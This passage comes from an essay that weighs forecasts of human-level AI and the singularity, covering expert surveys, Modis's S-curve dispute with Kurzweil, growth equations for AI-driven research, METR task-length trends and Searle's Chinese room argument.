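The claim that Singularitarian thinking was pervasive is harder to support. Müller and Bostrom reproduce a poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, which many prominent AI researchers attended. Asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41 per cent of the 123 respondents chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent chose "never". Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* had come out the year before, and most of the respondents evidently did not agree with it. Opinion may have changed by 2012, but Fisher and Severini infer that Singularitarian ideas influenced the answers without showing that they did.

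### Surveys with wider samples

AI Impacts, a research group, has since surveyed far more researchers. It invited authors from two leading machine-learning conferences in 2016 and 2022, and from six publication venues starting in 2023. Its definition of HLMI is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring that machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Other respondents estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable.

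| Survey taken | Responses | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the most recent results in September 2026, when they were more than eighteen months old. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10 per cent. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake.

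The early surveys in this series support Fisher and Severini. In 2016, researchers who had published at general machine-learning conferences gave a date about twenty years later than Müller and Bostrom's overall median, though they were asked about a harder standard. Toby Walsh's survey from that period gives a similar picture. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that his two groups of AI and robotics experts gave medians of 2065 and 2061. The 548 non-experts, who were reading an online article about a poker-playing AI, gave 2039. Enthusiasm for the subject may have led people to predict earlier dates more than expertise did.

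By December 2024, however, the median estimate among ordinary conference authors had moved to 2042. Participants in the AGI conferences had given almost the same date twelve years earlier, but for a less strict standard. A weak transformationalist can now cite an expert median around mid-century without relying on a sample from Bostrom's own conferences.

The change does not seem to come from inviting different people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2023 survey, reports that respondents who had published at the original two conferences held opinions very similar to those of the full sample. The change also does not follow the familiar pattern in which human-level AI is always about 25 years away, which Müller and Bostrom mention as a weakness of such predictions. In the eight years from 2016 to 2024, the expected wait fell by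 27 years, from 45 to 18.

The largest drop, of twelve years, came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. If researchers had taken their dates from a theory of accelerating history, one new product should not have changed them so much. They may have overreacted to ChatGPT or its publicity, but they seem to have been responding to AI systems rather than to Kurzweil's curves. This is some evidence against the claim that the surveys, at least in recent years, merely repackage Singularitarian assumptions.

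Selection could still affect the AI Impacts surveys, since most of the people invited did not respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace, who leads the surveys, argues that the effect is probably small. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk. AI Impacts paid respondents, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only about 10 per cent said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about those impacts gave the same median risk of extinction or severe disempowerment as everyone else, 5 per cent. This comparison is persuasive for the risk estimates, but Grace does not report a similar one for the HLMI date.

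She does mention one bias that affects dates, which is that people who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were less likely to respond and expected HLMI earlier. A more representative sample would probably have given an earlier date. AI Impacts also thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the venues it samples. Those researchers may well expect faster progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at frontier AI companies. Although company researchers see the newest systems first, they have also chosen to spend their careers building them, so it is not obvious that including more of them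 would make the survey more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey in 2019, with a response rate of 20 per cent. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares the demographic characteristics of respondents and non-respondents and finds no worrying level of bias. This is somewhat reassuring, but two people of the same age, sex and nationality can have very different opinions about AGI, and there is no good record of non-respondents' opinions.

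### What a median date measures

Selection bias is a smaller problem than question wording. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave very different dates for two nearly equivalent questions, and the gap remained in December 2024, when respondents put the automation of all occupations 56 years later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some respondents received the question about HLMI and others the question about full automation, so the gap between the answers does not require any individual to be inconsistent. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a gap this large is very unlikely to come from differences between the two groups and must come mostly from differences between the questions.

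*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mainly drafted under human direction, offers the explanation that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey question is about when occupations become *automatable*, not when machines will actually replace workers, so this explanation doesn't fit. According to Portfolio, the survey team considers the size of the gap unclear and thinks that the different definitions and wording explain part of it. Perhaps the word "task" makes people think of things that a computer already does well, while "occupation" makes them think of nurses and plumbers. If so, a researcher who answers "2042" may not have considered every task.

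Smaller choices about question framing and statistical method also affect the result. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year in which a milestone reaches a given probability, and others for the probability by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must use judgement both in fitting a continuous probability curve to each person's few answers and in combining the curves. The choice of average can also matter. In Müller and Bostrom's data, the median year for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because some people gave dates very far in the future.

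In October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers using a looser definition of AGI, as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3 per cent said that AGI already existed. The poll is too small to represent the field, but so many respondents would be unlikely to say that machines can already do every task better and more cheaply than people.

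A single median date is therefore a poor measure of how probable experts think a transformation is, because it depends on the question's wording and nobody knows which wording best captures what they believe. The change in answers to the same question is more informative. Between 2022 and 2024, the median date moved 17 years earlier for HLMI and 66 years earlier for the automation of all occupations. Researchers came to expect AGI sooner whichever question they answered, although this does not show that they were right to.

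Grace accepts that the forecasts are probably not very reliable, but argues that policy always depends on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever happens to be in charge. This is a reasonable argument for asking the question and for treating AGI within a few decades as a serious possibility. It gives weaker support to the inference in *Superintelligence* from what experts said to what is likely to happen. Müller and Bostrom wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions.

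### The LEAP panel and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports AGI forecasts from April and May of that year. It defines AGI as AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

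The median date of 2050 applies only to futures in which AGI arrives before 2100, and people who quote the date alone leave out the median 80 per cent probability that it will. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent, and would not reach even odds until later. Bostrom's argument uses the same multiplication.

The panelists were also predicting what other panelists would say, which is not quite the same as predicting the event. In an earlier LEAP report, the average expert expected 23 per cent of panelists to say that AI in 2030 most closely matched a "rapid" progress scenario. The report originally presented this figure as the probability of the scenario itself, and the institute corrected it after readers objected, as a comment on *Introducing LEAP* describes.

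Metaculus, a website where volunteers make and update forecasts, gives much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, its list of questions on AGI showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts like these, of when AI will pass specified tests, have moved from about fifty years away to about five, even where the tests include robotics. The 2032 date falls within the range of median dates given by the *AI 2027* team, 2030 to 2035.

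Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, so Fisher and Severini's selection objection applies to them at least as much as to Müller and Bostrom's respondents. The tests also set a different standard from LEAP's, so the eighteen years between 2032 and 2050 do not measure how much the two groups disagree.

### Giving reasons for the probabilities

A weak transformationalist can argue from trends in AI capabilities instead of surveys. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034, and 75 per cent by 2045. These estimates are based mainly on the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. AGI could come sooner if AI speeds up AI research, or later if computing power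 runs short or today's systems have a weakness hidden by their other limitations. Part of the probability after 2045 allows for the chance of being "fundamentally wrong about everything".

The author separately estimates the pace of diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, and gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90 per cent of them. Combined with a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2034, this gives at least a 25 per cent chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs by 2044.

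These numbers are one person's judgement, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones. But the author gives reasons for them, so a critic can argue that the trend will not last, or that firms will take longer than ten years to adopt the technology. A survey median is much harder to dispute, because the respondents may have had many different reasons for their dates and the survey recorded only the dates.

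## Weak skepticism: progress will slow

Weak skeptics agree with transformationalists that people can forecast technological change over decades or longer, but they expect slower or smaller change than transformationalists do. Theodore Modis, a physicist who runs a forecasting firm, has argued with Kurzweil since the mid-2000s about which curve the history of technology follows, partly over data that Modis collected himself. Economists have another reason to expect a slowdown, since research seems to get harder as knowledge grows. They can express this in an equation that also shows how AI could reverse the slowdown.

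### The logistic equation

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that nothing real grows exponentially for long. He starts from a rule that biologists use for animal populations, in which growth is proportional both to the present size of the population and to the room it has left. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply slowly at first because there are few of them, fastest when the field is half full, and slowly again as the grass runs out. If *X* is the size of the population, *M* its ceiling and α its growth rate at the start, the rule is:

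*X*′ = α*X*(1 − *X*/*M*)

The solution is the logistic function, which gives an S-curve:

*X*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + *e*<sup>−α(*t* − *t*₀)</sup>)

Here *t*₀ is the moment when *X* reaches half the ceiling. While *X* is small compared with *M*, the bracket in the first equation is close to 1 and the rule reduces to *X*′ = α*X*, so every S-curve of this kind begins with exponential growth.

The two curves stay close for a long time. When the S-curve has reached *pM*, a share *p* of its ceiling *M*, the exponential that matches its early part is at *pM*/(1 − *p*), which is higher by a proportion of *p*/(1 − *p*).

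| Share of the ceiling reached | How far the exponential is above the S-curve |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11.1% |
| 13% | 14.9% |
| 25% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 100% |

At 5 per cent of the ceiling, ordinary errors of measurement could hide the difference. Modis thinks that most people would call a gap of 15 per cent significant, so he treats 13 per cent of the ceiling as the point where nobody can still confuse the curves. (He describes the gaps as fractions of the ceiling, but they are fractions of the S-curve's current value.)

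In practice, telling the curves apart is harder than this. A forecaster who does not know the ceiling cannot draw the matching exponential and has to fit one to the data, which brings it closer to the S-curve. In Modis's own example of American oil, an exponential fitted cumulative production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve did. The two separated only when production had reached about 20 per cent of the ceiling, after more than ninety years of data.

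Early data are also a poor guide to the height of the ceiling, and the estimate depends heavily on the period chosen. Modis fitted an S-curve to world population since the time of Christ and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, give or take 75 per cent. His curve for the twentieth century alone is already flattening, with the population still in the billions.

This is a good objection to anyone who takes smooth exponential growth as proof that no ceiling exists, but it does not show that a ceiling is near. A technology at 1 per cent of its ceiling can still grow a hundredfold and one at 5 per cent only twentyfold, but their growth so far could look the same.

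### How much growth is left

Modis needs a further argument to show that the ceiling is close. He gives the short version in *There Will Be No Singularity*, which discusses the "knee" of an exponential, the stage at which growth begins to look explosive. He argues that the knee cannot come after about 13 per cent of the ceiling, because by then the slowdown is visible. It also cannot come before about 10 per cent, because a process that has achieved less than a tenth of its potential cannot yet seriously affect society. He compares such a process to a tree seedling that a rabbit could still eat. Any trend that looks explosive today could then grow only seven- to tenfold, and he can think of no trend for which that would be alarming.

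The lower limit is the weak part of Modis's argument. How much a technology affects people depends on what it can do now, so one with an extremely high ceiling could affect them a great deal at 1 per cent of that ceiling. Two of the three examples in Modis's longer chapter fall below his limit. By his estimate, American oil production had reached only 7 per cent of its ceiling in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport, and world population was at 8 per cent when the population explosion began.

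His third example is the number of transistors on a microprocessor. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, expected three more generations of chips, and Modis calculated that these would raise the transistor count less than eightfold. The newest chip he considered, Intel's Poulson, had 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's M1 Max, released in 2021, has 57 billion, about eighteen times as many.

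Modis also believes that societies restrain dangerous trends without planning to. From the mid-1920s, road deaths in the United States stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for decades, although the number of cars kept rising. He thinks AIDS deaths levelled off in a similar way before effective drugs existed, through "subconscious collective concern". He does not explain how this concern would limit deaths. Almost everyone wants fewer deaths, whereas many companies and governments want more capable AI, so it is doubtful that the same restraint would apply.

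### Kurzweil's reply

In a reply printed after Modis's chapter, Kurzweil complains that his own book makes the same point about S-curves in almost the same words, and that Modis attacks a claim Kurzweil never made. The law of accelerating returns, he argues, describes the price and capacity of information technologies across a succession of S-curves. Economic output, car accidents, AIDS and population are not information technologies, so he thinks the law doesn't apply to them.

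He rejects two of the closer examples because they measure the wrong thing. The number of internet users must level off because the population is limited, so he would count bits instead. The number of transistors on a chip applies to only one stage in the history of computing. Calculations per second per dollar, adjusted for inflation, have grown for more than a century, through vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, and he sees no slowdown.

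Kurzweil's measure is limited because cheap computing does not in itself transform society. A large transformation should at some point show up in economic output. Modis finds that an S-curve fits American output since the late 1920s about three times better than an exponential does. His test is relevant to how computers have affected the economy, even if it provides little evidence about computers themselves.

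Modis also responds to the argument about successive S-curves. A series of small S-curves, he argues, can itself follow a larger one, which he calls an envelope. In his model, products and technologies last longest around the middle of the envelope, and their life cycles shorten as the series approaches its ceiling. A worker who loads computers onto trucks and notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to could conclude that the technology behind them is about 87 per cent exhausted. Kurzweil dismisses this as irrelevant, but it is central to the dispute, because he interprets the ever faster replacement of products as acceleration, while Modis interprets it as a sign that the technology is nearing its limit.

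Modis applied the idea to Microsoft's operating systems. Windows XP had lasted longest, Vista 57 per cent as long, and Windows 7 would last 53 per cent as long if its successor came out in 2012, as it did. He concluded that XP marked the middle of the envelope and that the series would end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 lasted more than six years, from July 2015 to October 2021, before Microsoft replaced it, while XP had lasted little more than five. Modis's method would now put the middle of the envelope at Windows 10. Someone living through a series of S-curves evidently cannot be sure where its middle is.

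Modis and Kurzweil differ most over the final limit to growth. Modis expects trends that look explosive to grow by at most another factor of about ten, while Kurzweil calculates from the physics of computation that computing could still become trillions of times cheaper. Vinge, who also commented on the chapter, asked what level of computing and software is enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach it. This is a better question, because a limit above that level would not prevent a singularity.

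Modis does not show that the ceiling on computing power is below the human brain's level. He thinks computing power will fall at least 25 orders of magnitude short of the 10<sup>50</sup> calculations per second that he says Kurzweil forecasts as the ultimate level, mainly because nobody will want more, just as drivers no longer demand faster cars. That still allows up to 10<sup>25</sup> calculations per second, a billion times Kurzweil's higher estimate for the brain. The limit could be much lower, but Modis would need a separate argument to put it below the brain's level.

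Kurzweil also points out that computers improve through software. He cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms sped it up by a further factor of roughly 43,000. The example shows that people can keep getting more out of computers after the hardware stops improving, though one planning problem does not establish a general rate of progress.

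### Modis's forecasts and what happened

Modis predicted in 2005 that internet use in the United States would level off at about 72 per cent of the population, and in 2012 he wrote that it had. Fisher and Severini put actual use at about 92 per cent and still rising. The error matters because this should have been an easy case. A share of a population cannot pass 100 per cent, so it has to level off somewhere, whereas many of the quantities in the debate over AI have no natural maximum.

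Fisher and Severini add that Modis offered the figure as notional and accepted that later data could change the curve. In his 2012 chapter, Modis also expected a new phase of internet growth after about a decade of calm. If a new S-curve can follow each old one, the later growth does not refute his theory. But in that case, we can infer little about the long run from a trend that levels off for a while, as Kurzweil had argued.

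Modis's most ambitious forecast uses milestones that Kurzweil also plotted. Modis collected 302 events, from the Big Bang to the internet, and grouped them into 28 clusters. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brought multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all 28 were equally important. The change is then inversely proportional to the wait, so a milestone followed by the next after 50 years brought twice as much change as one followed after 100. An exponential fitted to these values put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while an S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078.

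*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) reports that none of the five milestones had appeared. This counts against the exponential forecast, though Modis himself decided what qualified as a milestone. He changed his mind about the present in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025), which treats the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. That places the milestone ten years earlier than his S-curve had predicted and fourteen years later than the exponential forecast had.

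In the 2025 paper, Modis forecasts the next milestone for 2050 to 2052 and says that complexity will soon begin to decline. But he dates the internet milestone to 1995, 28 years before the AI milestone, and the next milestone would come 27 to 29 years after AI. He therefore predicts almost no change of pace before the middle of the century. In his forecast, the slowdown comes later, with the following milestones in 2085 to 2092 and in 2142 to 2163.

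Modis's method cannot test the main transformationalist claim. Because he assumes that all milestones are equally important, AI cannot turn out to be more important than the internet or the printing press. In his method, the amount of change a milestone brings depends only on the time until the next one. The list of milestones is also uncertain. ChatGPT supplied 25 of the 128 milestones in the 2025 paper, though Modis checked and edited them. In 2012 he conceded that bias toward recent events could by itself explain why milestones seem to cluster near the present. He now replies that the very greatest events are remembered.

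### The charge of historicism

Graeme Donald Snooks, a systems theorist, accuses Kurzweil and other transformationalists of historicism, which usually means the belief that history obeys laws that make its course predictable. According to Fisher and Severini, Snooks thinks the transformationalists' models are too simple to support their conclusions, and that explaining human development requires a more dynamic model. Harper (2020) reviews the book in which this criticism appeared in *Fresh Look at the Global History*, and reports that Snooks finds the main trend of history to be exponential rather than hyperbolic, so it never becomes infinite at a definite date.

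Snooks therefore rejects a singularity without predicting a slowdown, since an exponential trend keeps the same percentage rate of growth for ever. He also uses the method he criticises, looking for one trend that runs through the whole of history. In the same volume, Sergey Dobrolyubov accepts the general pattern of hyperbolic growth but questions its pace near the end, and dates the singularity to 3930. When competent people can fit an exponential, a hyperbola or an S-curve to the same long history, the data are not enough to choose between them.

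Fisher and Severini make a similar criticism of Modis. They argue that he puts rabbits, railways and the history of the universe into one class by calling S-curves natural, and that "the model assumes what it tries to explain". A biologist knows that rabbits stop multiplying when they run out of grass, and can measure the grass, but Modis does not explain what would run out for technology as a whole.

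### Three worlds and their missing units

Bottlenecks, rather than innovations, could grow out of control. Fisher and Severini describe three possible worlds of stagnation, steady state and singularity, which depend on whether bottlenecks (*B*) or innovations (*I*) grow faster. They take the idea of bottlenecks from economic research on the productivity slowdown, which suggests that weak innovation in one sector can hold back every sector that depends on it.

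However, neither quantity has a unit. It is unclear whether a shortage of electricity counts as one bottleneck or a thousand, or how many innovations equal one transistor. Without a way to measure these quantities, nobody can find out which of the three worlds they live in, and people can use the model only to describe opinions they already hold.

The lack of units also makes "exponential growth" ambiguous. Fisher and Severini ask whether exponential growth is more likely than a steady state, and they connect exponential growth with the singularity. But they assume that innovations add to technology in proportion to existing technology. If bottlenecks merely keep pace, technology then grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth but is also what economists would call a steady state. A singularity in the strict sense requires the percentage itself to rise.

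Modis fits the model less neatly than they suggest. He puts little weight on unforeseen events such as war or economic crisis, which they give as the reason skeptics like him would doubt the singularity world. He is struck by how closely world population kept to an S-curve through two world wars.

### A growth equation with units

Economists have a standard equation that does the same work with quantities people can measure. Let *A* be the stock of ideas, *R* the number of researchers, and *g* the percentage rate at which the stock of ideas grows:

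*g* = *a* × *R* × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

The constant *a* sets the scale, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a given number of researchers always produces the same percentage growth. If β is 1, each doubling of the stock of ideas halves the percentage growth each researcher produces. Everything on the right except *R* is research productivity, the growth each researcher contributes.

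This gives Fisher and Severini's *B* and *I* a possible meaning. *B* can stand for the rate at which research productivity falls, which is β × *g* per cent a year, and *I* for the percentage growth in the number of researchers. *g* rises if the number of researchers grows faster than research productivity falls, and falls if the number grows more slowly. Both quantities are now in per cent per year, and readers can look them up.

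In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research productivity was falling in many fields, including computer chips, farming and medicine. Across the American economy, it halved about every 13 years, a fall of roughly 5 per cent a year. At that rate, a country has to double its number of researchers about every 13 years to keep growth constant.

Fisher and Severini cite this finding as evidence against transformationalists, who on their account would expect research productivity to double. But Kurzweil expects technology to keep doubling, which can happen even while each researcher achieves less. Bloom and colleagues calculate that by 2014 each doubling under Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, yet the law held for those four decades because companies kept hiring. The finding does threaten the future of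 such trends, since companies cannot keep multiplying their human researchers for ever.

The equation also gives a different slowdown from Modis's. If the number of researchers stops growing, *g* falls toward zero, but *A* keeps growing and never reaches a ceiling. With β at 1, for example, the stock of ideas grows by the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

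β measures how much harder each advance makes the next one, and it varies widely between fields. It equals the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which ideas grow. In the American economy as a whole, research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year while the measure of ideas grew by less than 2 per cent, so β is about 3. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year, but the number of transistors grew by about 35 per cent a year in continuous terms, so β is only about 0.2.

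### What changes if AI does the research

So far the number of researchers has depended on births, schools and budgets. If AI systems could do research, the number might depend on the stock of ideas, because better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers. In the simplest case, *R* is proportional to *A*, so twice the stock of ideas means twice as many researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*<sup>1−β</sup>. As ideas accumulate, it rises if β is below 1, stays constant if β is 1, and falls if β is above 1.

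Suppose the stock of ideas starts at 1 and grows at a rate of 5 per cent a year.

| Stock of ideas | β = 0.5: growth rate | β = 0.5: year reached | β = 2: growth rate | β = 2: year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 2 | 7.1% | 12 | 2.5% | 20 |
| 4 | 10% | 20 | 1.25% | 60 |
| 8 | 14.1% | 26 | 0.63% | 140 |
| 16 | 20% | 30 | 0.31% | 300 |

With β at 0.5, the first doubling takes twelve years and the fourth takes four. The stock of ideas would become infinite in year 40, which is impossible, so some limit that the equation leaves out, such as energy or materials, would have to slow growth before then. With β at 2, AI researchers multiply just as readily, but ideas get harder to find even faster. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and by year 300 growth has almost stopped. AI that improves AI can therefore cause an intelligence explosion only if the improvements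 come faster than research gets harder.

By this standard, chips meet the threshold for explosive growth, while the American economy falls far short of it. Transformationalists can hope that AI research resembles chip research, but skeptics can reply that society changes only when the rest of the economy does.

Growth accelerates only if β is below a threshold, which depends on how fast the number of AI researchers grows as ideas accumulate. If doubling the stock of ideas quadruples the number of AI researchers, perhaps because a richer economy also builds more computers, the threshold is 2. For the economy as a whole, where β is about 3, each doubling of ideas would have to increase the number of researchers more than eightfold for growth to accelerate. If many of the gains go to purposes other than research, the threshold falls below 1.

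The calculation also assumes that AI can do the entire job. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the work in a research project almost instantly, but people still have to do the other 10 per cent at the old speed, one step after another. The project goes at most ten times faster, however good the AI becomes. If AI can do only half the work, it goes at most twice as fast. Such a bottleneck can slow growth even where β is low.

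### The economic case for and against an explosion

William Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for early signs of such acceleration in economic statistics. He built a growth model in which computing can replace other inputs, including labour, and worked out which trends should appear in the data if a singularity were approaching. For example, productivity growth should accelerate, and a rising share of income should go to the owners of capital as machines replace workers. Taken together, his tests suggested that the singularity was not near.

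This is a better test than fitting curves to milestones, because Nordhaus used his model to specify in advance what would count as evidence. But his data predate ChatGPT, and an acceleration that began inside AI laboratories might be well under way before it appeared in national productivity figures. The tests are good evidence that computers had not started an economic explosion by the late 2010s, but much weaker evidence about how AI systems that can do research would affect the economy.

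Tom Davidson made the opposite case in a 2021 report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He defined explosive growth as an increase in world output of more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times the recent rate. He argued that the old feedback between population and invention weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because an economy can use its output to build more AI workers without waiting for a generation to grow up. Unlike a simple extension of the trend, this argument explains both why growth accelerated in the distant past and why it has since stopped accelerating. But it depends on AI being able to replace people in nearly all kinds of work.

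Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, address the objection that ideas are getting harder to find. They describe two kinds of feedback that can offset this difficulty. Technological feedback occurs when progress in one field of research helps others, and economic feedback occurs when higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are stronger than the diminishing returns to research. Since better chips can help software research and better software can help chip design, a field whose own β is too high for an explosion might still take part in one.

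In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research, with only 5 per cent automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. They assume the full automation of software research, so the six years are not a forecast of when a singularity will come. They also find that bottlenecks do not change the result as long as the automation of tasks advances fast enough. A weak skeptic can accept these findings but doubt that automation will advance that fast.

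### Evidence from AI research

Whether AI is already speeding up its own development is partly a question of definition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, presents simple models of how AI may accelerate AI research. In a post for METR (2026), two of the economists complain that people use "recursive self-improvement" in very different senses, causing a lot of confusion. The definition matters because a company whose AI writes useful code for the next AI has some feedback, but under the growth equation, growth can almost stop even with some feedback, as in the case above.

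The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed mostly described a gradual path. AI would first act as a tool that makes each researcher faster, then take over parts of projects under human direction, and finally carry out whole cycles of research. Bottlenecks would remain for most of this time because people would still have to supervise the work. One professor expected that once people became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means". The researchers largely agreed on the early stages but disagreed about what would follow, when the value of β would matter most.

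There is good evidence that AI can do more of the work than before. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) reports that the length of task leading systems could complete, measured by how long it would take a person, rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, about 6 hours in 2025 and about 12 hours in early 2026. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argues that many of an AI researcher's tasks take only a few hours, so they are now short enough for these systems to complete.

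Fisher and Severini report a worry from the skeptical literature that if AI systems learn increasingly from text written by other AI systems, their training data may deteriorate until they merely repeat themselves. Researchers call this model collapse. It could still happen, but the length of task that AI could complete grew about eighteenfold between 2024 and early 2026, which is evidence against it.

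The same numbers cannot settle the dispute between Kurzweil and Modis, however, because the 1,440-fold growth in task length since 2022 could be the early part of an S-curve. METR, which produces the measurements, also warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. METR would need longer tasks to detect whether progress levels off above that length.

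Longer task length also doesn't show that AI research itself has become faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that task length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Feedback from AI to AI research would produce faster doubling. But companies also spent far more on chips and staff in those years, and in the growth equation, adding human researchers raises *g* in the same way as adding AI researchers. To separate these causes, economists would need to know how much of the extra research effort came from AI and whether progress grew faster than spending and staff.

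## Strong skepticism: machines cannot think, or the forecast cannot be made

Fisher and Severini's label "strong skeptic" covers two groups with little in common. Deniers hold that machine intelligence is impossible. Abstainers hold that nobody can make a reliable long-range forecast about AI, or that such forecasts deserve less attention than short-range ones. Deniers make a longer-range and more confident forecast than most transformationalists, because if machine intelligence is impossible, AGI will never exist. Abstainers should find that forecast as hard to accept as Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

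### The Chinese room

The deniers' most famous argument is a thought experiment from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980). Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back when he receives certain others. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the symbols he receives include questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Since he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that no computer understands Chinese just by running a program.

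His target was a view he called "strong AI", which holds that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. It is a theory about minds and does not concern how capable machines will become. A decade later, Searle put the argument into premises in a *Scientific American* article, which MIT's *John R. Searle, “Is the brain’s mind a computer program?”* (2015) excerpts for students:

1. **Programs are formal.** A program consists of rules for manipulating symbols, and the rules make no reference to what the symbols mean. It has syntax only.
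2. **Minds have contents.** A person who thinks about an election is thinking about something in the world. Human thought has semantics, or meaning.
3. **Syntax is not enough for semantics.** Someone can follow every rule for arranging symbols without learning what any of them mean. The Chinese room is supposed to show this.

It follows that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. Most of the dispute is about the third premise and whether the Chinese room thought experiment supports it.

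According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system, including its rules and notes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand a word of Chinese. But here Searle assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person does not, which supporters of the systems reply deny. He adds that the part of the man that handles Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another, but this also assumes the point in dispute.

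Others doubt that intuitions about the room are reliable. The roboticist Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, estimated that a person following such rules by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years for each second of intelligent conversation. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a related point with an analogy included in MIT's excerpts. Someone who waves a magnet in a dark room sees no light, but light is still electromagnetic. Searle replied that electromagnetic waves have physical effects, while symbols, purely as symbols, can only lead to the next step of the program.

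This reply defends Searle's argument but narrows its conclusion. A real computer has physical effects, and Searle accepted that it was logically possible for one to give off consciousness as it gives off heat, though he considered the idea scientifically out of the question. But his argument shows at most that the program alone would not explain that consciousness.

The argument predates today's language models, which are neural networks. These networks learn from examples instead of following rules that programmers wrote by hand. Searle considered an early form of them in 1990. He imagined a gym full of people who speak only English, each doing the job of one node in the network, and said that nobody in the gym would understand Chinese. One person can do in sequence any calculation that many people can do in parallel, so if the argument works against a rule book, it works against a neural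 network too.

### What Searle and McGinn denied

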